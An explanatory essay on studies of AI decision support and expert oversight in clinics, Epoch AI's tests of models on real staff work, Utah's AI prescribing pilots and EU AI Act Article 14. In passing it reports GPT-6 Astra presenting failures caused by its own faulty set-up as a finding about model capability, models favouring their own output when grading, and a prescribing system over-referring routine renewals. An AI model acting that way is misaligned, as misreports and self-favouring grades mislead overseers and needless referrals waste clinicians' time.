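A study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, could distinguish better decisions from better notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a plan for each, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then independently examined and treated each patient before comparing the worker's two plans. For 491 patients, the plans were in random order and the physician didn't know which one the model had influenced. Three academic physicians judged some of the plans from the written notes alone.

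The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients. The academic physicians, who had only the notes, preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

The laboratory results were mixed. The model's advice led workers to drop malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add tests for urinary infection and anaemia that came back negative. It didn't significantly increase the number of cases they detected. These results are harder to dismiss than the ratings because they don't depend on a physician's opinion.

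The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and workers followed about a third. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Automation bias can't be the whole explanation, because they rejected most of the advice. They may also have taken less care than usual, because they knew that nobody would treat a patient according to their plan.

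This result makes the Penda figures harder to interpret. The Penda graders also worked from notes, so part of the fall in "errors" may have come from officers writing better notes. Better notes are useful, for instance to the next clinician who sees the patient, but they are a different benefit from correct treatment.

### The randomised trial at Penda

In a second Penda study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

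Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. But the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, and one clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial doesn't establish whether the tool reduces treatment failure.

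As in Nigeria, the notes improved. Expert reviewers were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. But the researchers found no clear difference in prescriptions for antibiotics or malaria drugs.

The trial could have missed a real benefit for three reasons. Only about one patient in fifty had a treatment failure, which left little room to improve. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, at the same company, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from the tool. Finally, two weeks is a short time for harm to appear. Michigan Public (2026) quotes Njeri, a clinician who says she would have missed one child's illness without AI Consult: "That child would have just gone home." A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. If she had sent the child home, the harm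 might have appeared months later.

Agweyu and colleagues also asked an expert panel to review 1,000 red alerts. The panel judged the model's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers fully followed the advice 195 times, partly followed it 573 times and ignored it 232 times. The panel considered only 284 of these responses justified.

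At Penda, the model corrected the clinicians more reliably than they corrected the model. The panel may have judged the officers too harshly, since an officer can have good reasons that aren't recorded, such as a patient who can't pay for another test. But officers would need such reasons very often to explain the 716 responses the panel judged unjustified. GPT-4o was already an old model at the time of the trial, and a current one would probably give fewer than 42 bad recommendations.

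These findings concern people with three or four years of training, so they don't show how well an experienced specialist would filter the same advice. In Nigeria, the model's advice did not come close to the decisions of fully trained physicians.

### Hand grading at Epoch AI

Outside medicine, some of the most recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress and has tested whether models could do its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders applied the standards Epoch expects of an employee.

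*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the criteria, and that none of their work was good enough to accept without changes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, whereas someone who had run such experiments would have suspected the set-up.

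The second round, in November 2026, included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious weakness in a model used as a grader.

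A model can score 82 per cent and still produce no acceptable work, because one serious fault can make a whole piece of work unacceptable. If a report has to meet 20 requirements and a model has an independent 95 per cent chance of meeting each one, the whole report will be acceptable only 36 per cent of the time. Somebody still has to find the fault, and recognising it often takes an expert.

An earlier MIT study used a lower bar, which was whether work was usable without edits. Fortune (2026) reports that models met it in about 65 per cent of tasks in late 2025, but that their chance of producing "superior" work never exceeded 50 per cent. The 65 per cent is a share of tasks, whereas Epoch's figure is a share of the criteria within tasks, so the two don't measure the same thing.

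Epoch's tests cover a few tasks at one organisation, whose staff know exactly what they want and may judge the output strictly. The results are also changing quickly. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### What knowledge tests leave out

A test of medical knowledge supplies the facts of the case in writing, but in a clinic somebody has to obtain them by examining the patient or asking the right question. A doctor's ability to do this is the most obvious advantage over a model that reads notes, though the Nigerian study suggests it is only part of the difference. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The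 physicians may have relied on things they saw and didn't write down, or on experience of which illnesses are common in Kano. Some of the gap may also come from different habits, with neither side clearly right.

Experts also know what is possible where they work. An early version of AI Consult showed a red alert whenever parts of a patient's history were missing. Asking for this information was reasonable, but meeting every request would have required officers to document visits very differently, so Penda relaxed the rule. Officers' feedback also helped stop the tool from suggesting tests that Penda's clinics couldn't do. Penda had considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but in testing, officers had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to take back.

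A language model can interpret all of this. Once Penda's staff had put their rules into the prompt, GPT-4o could apply them on every visit. But the model could not have learned from medical texts which tests a clinic in Nairobi could do that month. When a machine breaks or a new drug arrives, the clinic's staff will know first.

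## How should expert correction be built into a system?

Penda's staff improved AI Consult by telling its developers which tests their clinics could do. Developers often ask experts for much less. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022), in *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, interviewed 68 developers building AI for places with few resources. The developers treated experts, such as farmers and radiologists, as data collectors and gave them standardised, repetitive tasks. When the experts' data was poor, the developers blamed them for being corrupt, lazy or non-compliant, and tried to discipline them.

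Some field workers may well have been careless, but others may have left a box empty because they knew the question made no sense for that crop or patient. A developer who only counts empty boxes can't tell the difference. The interviews were with developers, so they show how developers saw the experts, not how well the experts worked.

*What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 papers that describe building a machine-learning system. It found 44 instances of experts helping to collect data, usually by labelling it, but only four of experts choosing variables and four of experts helping to decide what the algorithm should predict and how people should use it. Experts contributed to more than one phase of development in only 18 papers.

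Fifty-one of the papers give no explicit criteria for who counts as an expert, and in 29 of these the reviewers couldn't infer any. In one case where they could, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. The review included only papers with a phrase such as "domain expert" in the title, so it probably underrepresents developers who pay less attention to experts.

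### What an hour of expert time buys

An expert who only supplies labels has no chance to say that the question is wrong. The intensive care clinicians exposed the miscoded coma scores because the researchers asked them to judge rules. Labeling patients as "died" or "survived" would have added nothing, since the hospital already knew who had died.

Labelling also takes a lot of experts' time. If three radiologists each spend a minute on each of 10,000 X-rays, the labels take 500 hours. The 15 clinicians who rated the 126 intensive care rules spent about ten hours in total. Rating rules can't replace labelling, but it adds little to the time required. Deeper involvement takes far more time, such as the 8,000 hours Duke staff spent on Sepsis Watch.

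Developers may also struggle to get any of an expert's time. In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran followed AI developers at a large fashion company for four years. They compared a project in which the developers obtained the experts' knowledge with one in which they didn't. The developers couldn't order anyone to help. They were better able to obtain knowledge about a task when it was clear whose job the task was, when it was central to that job, and when everyone did it in much the same way.

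A hospital could use these conditions to plan. Checking drug doses is a central part of a pharmacist's job, so developers know whom to ask. But nurses, doctors and social workers may share discharge planning and each do it differently, so a team that interviews only one of them would learn only one version of the job. The comparison covers only two projects in one company, though. Experts anywhere may also hold back what they know if they expect the tool to replace them.

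### Who defines the problem and the label

The first choice is who decides what the model should predict. Epic's first sepsis model was trained on a label that partly recorded when clinicians had acted, whereas clinicians at Duke helped define the label for their model. These cases support involving experts before anyone collects data, but neither shows how much their input helped.

The experts should include people who will act on the output. For a sepsis alert, that means including a ward nurse who knows whether anyone has time to answer it at 4 am, as well as a specialist who can define sepsis. The team can then write down the decision the model will inform, the label, and how the label could be wrong. For the invented hospital model that predicted transfers to intensive care, they would have noted that some patients who need intensive care are not transferred because no bed is free, and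 that some are transferred only for routine observation after surgery.

Developers still have to question what experts propose. At MultiCo, the HR team itself chose managers' appraisals as the label, and these may have carried the managers' preferences into the tool.

### Reviewing variables and rules blind

Before a model is released, experts can ask who records each variable, when they record it, and what a missing entry means. Those questions would have led them to the antibiotic orders in Epic's model, the breathing tubes in the intensive care data and the heart rates stored as zero in the pneumonia data. This review needs no special software and works even when nobody can interpret the model.

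If the model has readable rules, clinicians can also rate them without seeing how many patients died, as they did in the intensive care study. Hiding the outcomes should matter because people can easily explain a result once they know it. The doctors on the pneumonia project quickly found a sensible reason for the asthma pattern, but a clinician who can explain any pattern will never flag one as strange. The intensive care study did not compare blind ratings with informed ones, so this argument for blind review is based only on reasoning.

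There is better evidence for investigating a disagreement before deleting the rule, since the researchers blamed the clinicians for half of the largest disagreements.

### Recording a judgment before showing the model's output

To counter automation bias, a system can require the expert to enter an opinion before it displays the model's output, but an experiment suggests that this has drawbacks. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with advice from an AI system. Those who had to enter a provisional answer before seeing the advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

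Committing to an answer therefore seems to make people more stubborn without making them better at telling when the model is wrong. They catch more of its errors but also overturn more of its correct answers, which helps when the model is weak and does harm when it is strong. The experiment was small, but its result fits the finding that people hold on to their first assessments even when the AI is more accurate.

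The better reason to record an expert's first judgment is that it lets the hospital measure the expert's contribution. If a radiologist enters "benign", sees the model's "malignant" and changes the answer, the hospital can later check which answer was right. Without the first entry, it can't distinguish a radiologist who agreed from one who gave in. A formula that adds the expert's opinion to the model's prediction also needs an opinion that the model hasn't influenced.

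A hospital could do this for a random tenth of cases instead of all of them, but it would take longer to collect enough errors. If the model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the hospital needs 10,000 cases to get 50 model errors in that tenth, and 50 is a modest number for estimating how many errors its experts catch.

### Which cases to send to an expert

Experts do more good when they review the right cases. Learning to defer is a method in which a computer learns from past cases which ones to pass to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) gave it that name in *Predict Responsibly*. The rule is to send a case to the expert when

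expected loss with the expert + cost of the review < expected loss with the model alone

Loss here means the harm from a wrong decision multiplied by its probability. All three quantities must be in the same unit, such as money or minutes of expert time.

Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a flag picks out 100 cases that contain 30 of those errors. In flagged and unflagged cases alike, the expert catches 80 per cent of the model's errors and wrongly overturns 5 per cent of its correct answers.

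| | 100 flagged cases | 900 other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 30 | 20 |
| Errors the expert would catch | 24 | 16 |
| Errors the expert would add | 3.5 | 44 |
| Errors left after review | 9.5 | 48 |

If the expert reviews only the flagged cases, the total falls from 50 errors to 29.5, with 9.5 left in the flagged cases and 20 in the cases nobody reviews. Having the expert review everything raises the total to 57.5 and takes ten times as long.

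The improvement depends entirely on the flag. A hundred cases chosen at random would contain about five errors. The expert would correct four of them but introduce 4.75 new ones, leaving slightly more errors than before. With the good flag, it takes about five reviews to remove one error. At three minutes per review, that is 15 minutes per error, which is worth spending on a missed cancer but may not be on a poorly worded letter.

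The simplest method is to flag cases for the expert when the model is uncertain. But some of these cases are as hard for the expert as for the model, and sending them on wastes time. The rule therefore compares the model's loss with the expert's. To learn this rule, a computer needs past cases that record the model's output, the expert's decision and the right answer.

Flagging cases by the model's uncertainty also misses errors it makes with confidence, such as the pneumonia models' errors about asthma. A hospital can add flags for known gaps, for example by flagging every bleeding patient whose record doesn't say whether they take blood thinners. It can also send experts a few randomly chosen unflagged cases, because otherwise it will never learn about the 20 errors in the right-hand column.

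### Deferral in clinical data

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinical test of this idea called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). CoDoC uses the AI model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each past patient to learn the range of scores in which clinicians do better than the model. New cases in that range go to clinicians, and the model decides the rest. CoDoC doesn't need access to the images or the model's internals.

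On British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25 per cent fewer false positives than the usual process, in which two radiologists read each scan and a third settles disagreements. It did not miss more cancers, and it cut clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15 per cent with three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

All of this came from old records. The clinicians had read those images as part of their ordinary work, and they might read more carefully, or tire sooner, if they were given a stream of cases that were difficult for a computer.

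Newer work supports dividing cases between experts and the AI system. This arrangement performed best in the 2026 chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The MASAI trial used random assignment to test a milder version, in which the AI system's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. MASAI is the best evidence that a score can safely direct experts' attention in real care, though a radiologist still read every image. However, the rule that Alur and colleagues tried on bleeding patients missed too many bad outcomes to meet the clinical guidelines.

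A system can also refer too many decisions to experts. Utah has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, and the head of the state's AI office told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the system had been overly cautious, often passing uncontroversial decisions to doctors. This caution is sensible at first, while nobody knows the model's error rate, but every needless referral takes time the doctor could spend on other patients.

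### What to record about an override

Overrides need to be logged if anyone is to learn from them. The Allegheny hotline workers corrected faulty risk scores one family at a time and apparently never recognised the software fault behind them. Each correction would have looked like ordinary discretion. Someone who compared a few months of overrides might have noticed that many involved families with a long history that the score had ignored.

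A useful log records the output as the expert saw it, the model version, the final decision and the expert's reason. The expert should note whether they knew a fact that the model lacked. In the earlier made-up example, a physician's overrides reduced errors among patients on blood thinners but added far more errors among other patients. Without the physician's reasons, the hospital would see only that the overrides did more harm than good, and might ban them all. With the reasons, the hospital could keep the useful overrides and add blood thinners to the model's inputs.

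When an expert disagrees with the model, someone has to find out what happened to the patient or applicant. An employer such as MultiCo could advance some of the disputed applicants at random. A hospital can't do that with suspected sepsis, but it can have specialists review disputed cases without telling them which judgment was the model's and which was the clinician's. No trial has tested either proposal.

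Developers should treat an expert's override as a report of a possible fault. If they simply retrained the model on overrides as though these were correct, it would learn the experts' hunches along with the facts. The remedy may be a new variable, a corrected record or a change in what the tool can suggest, as when Penda stopped AI Consult from recommending unavailable tests.

Doctronic's pilot has one version of such a log. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that the company had rated the medical risk of each disagreement between its AI and the supervising clinicians, and had rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Rating disagreements is more informative than counting them, because one dangerous renewal matters more than twenty minor objections. But the company supplied the ratings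 itself and has an interest in low ones.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah went further and approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians' review loosens after 100 patients and again after 500.

The AI may prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, such as tretinoin and clindamycin. It must turn away or refer anyone under 18, anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. The state calls these exclusions hard stops. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages as follows:

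1. Two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the fact. To get here, the AI and the physicians must agree in at least 95 per cent of cases, with no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases".
3. Physicians audit at least 10 per cent of prescriptions each month, along with every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement. (Becker's describes a weekly sample.)

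In stage 2, a mistake reaches the patient before a doctor sees it. Evidence that the remaining mistakes are rare and easy to undo would justify moving to this stage. A cream that irritates the skin for a week is easy to undo, but a missed pregnancy is more serious, so the hard stops matter more than the agreement rate.

A hundred patients are too few to test hard stops well. Suppose ten of them have a condition that should trigger one. A system that misses one such patient in ten would still catch all ten about 35 per cent of the time. With 50 such patients, the chance of a perfect record would fall to about half a per cent. Real patients will arrive too slowly to show whether the stops are reliable, but testers can invent thousands of pregnant or underage applicants and see whether the system stops. The state plans to have outside firms stress-test these limits.

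The 95 per cent agreement is also hard to interpret. If the physicians see the AI's prescription before they decide, some of their agreement may be automation bias. If nearly all patients with mild acne should get the same cream, a system that prescribes it to everyone would also score well. The pilot could check both by having one physician choose a treatment for some patients without seeing the AI's choice. If two physicians who decide separately agree only 85 per cent of the time, for example, 95 per cent agreement with the AI would suggest that physicians are following it.

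Moving to stage 3 requires different evidence. By the 500th patient, some people will have used the treatment for weeks, so the company can count how many improved, had side effects or later saw a doctor about their skin. Agreement between the AI and physicians doesn't measure these outcomes. Random audits will also miss rare errors. If five of 1,000 monthly prescriptions are wrong, a 10 per cent sample has only a 41 per cent chance of including at least one. Auditors would find more errors if they also checked unusual cases, such as those of patients who changed an answer about pregnancy.

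A single count of reviewed cases can mislead, as Utah has learned in its pilot of Doctronic, an AI system that renews prescriptions. Physicians were to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Under that rule, 240 renewals of safe drugs and ten of a riskier one would have been enough to relax the checks on both. The state has since required 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before it relaxes the checks on that group.

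Nolla may, however, have a financial reason to want the review loosened, since reviews by two physicians are probably expensive for a service that costs a few dollars a month. The state says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases to doctors, but a doctor's time costs the company money under any agreement.

The safeguards are sensible for creams, and a missed benchmark blocks the next stage. But the thresholds of 100 and 500 patients are judgment calls, and the pilot has no comparison group. To test the effect of relaxing the review, the state could randomly assign patients between the 100th and 500th to review before or after the prescription goes out, and compare their results.

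### Who may stop the system

An expert who can reject one bad output may be unable to prevent the next. Arkansas nurses couldn't even change one person's hours of care, and the software's errors lasted until lawyers exposed them. In Utah, a pharmacist can refer any AI-generated renewal to a physician. The state can also take a drug off the list of those the AI can renew, as it did with butalbital and flecainide in Doctronic's pilot, or end a pilot at any time.

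The people with the most medical knowledge don't necessarily have the power to suspend a system. Utah's medical licensing board challenged the Doctronic pilot, arguing that the board was best placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care. The AI office declined to suspend the pilot because it found the system safe and licensed physicians were still involved, according to Hooper Lundy, a law firm. The board's chair was specifically worried that the list of drugs includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription.

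Both sides have a case. The board knows what can change in a patient's health over six months. It also represents a profession that may lose work to such systems, so a veto could protect doctors as well as patients. The AI office is meant to foster innovation as well as protect the public, so it has a reason to keep a pilot going. At the time, it had no reports of serious harm, but also no robust evidence of benefit.

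One compromise would let the board send a single group of drugs back to full physician review for a month while somebody checks its concern. A false alarm would take up some doctors' time, but patients would still get their medicines. The acne pilot has an automatic version of this for emergencies. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to physicians. Utah's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also requires every party, including the state's licensing division, to sign any change to the safety protocol. No study has compared ways of allocating the power to stop a system, so this part of the design rests on reasoning and a few disputes.

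Stopping the system also works only if people can take over. Physicians who have spent a year reviewing a small sample may be too few to handle every patient at once, and the Polish colonoscopy study suggests they may also be out of practice.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law makes some of these powers compulsory. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, for deciding who gets public benefits and for sorting emergency patients, as well as many medical devices. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate:

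- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Arkansas arrangement would be hard to reconcile with these duties.

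The Act requires that a person be able to override the system, but not that overrides improve its decisions. A hospital could train its radiologists, install a stop button and still end up with more errors than the model makes alone. Awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias. Radiologists in the mammography experiment followed wrong suggestions despite years of practice, and there is no evidence that a warning would have protected them. Recording experts' first judgments and logging their overrides would give an organisation evidence of whether its oversight works, but Article 14 doesn't specifically require either.

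The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postpones these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The duties generally don't apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date until its design changes significantly, so an employer that buys a hiring tool in 2027 may be able to use it for years without meeting Article 14.
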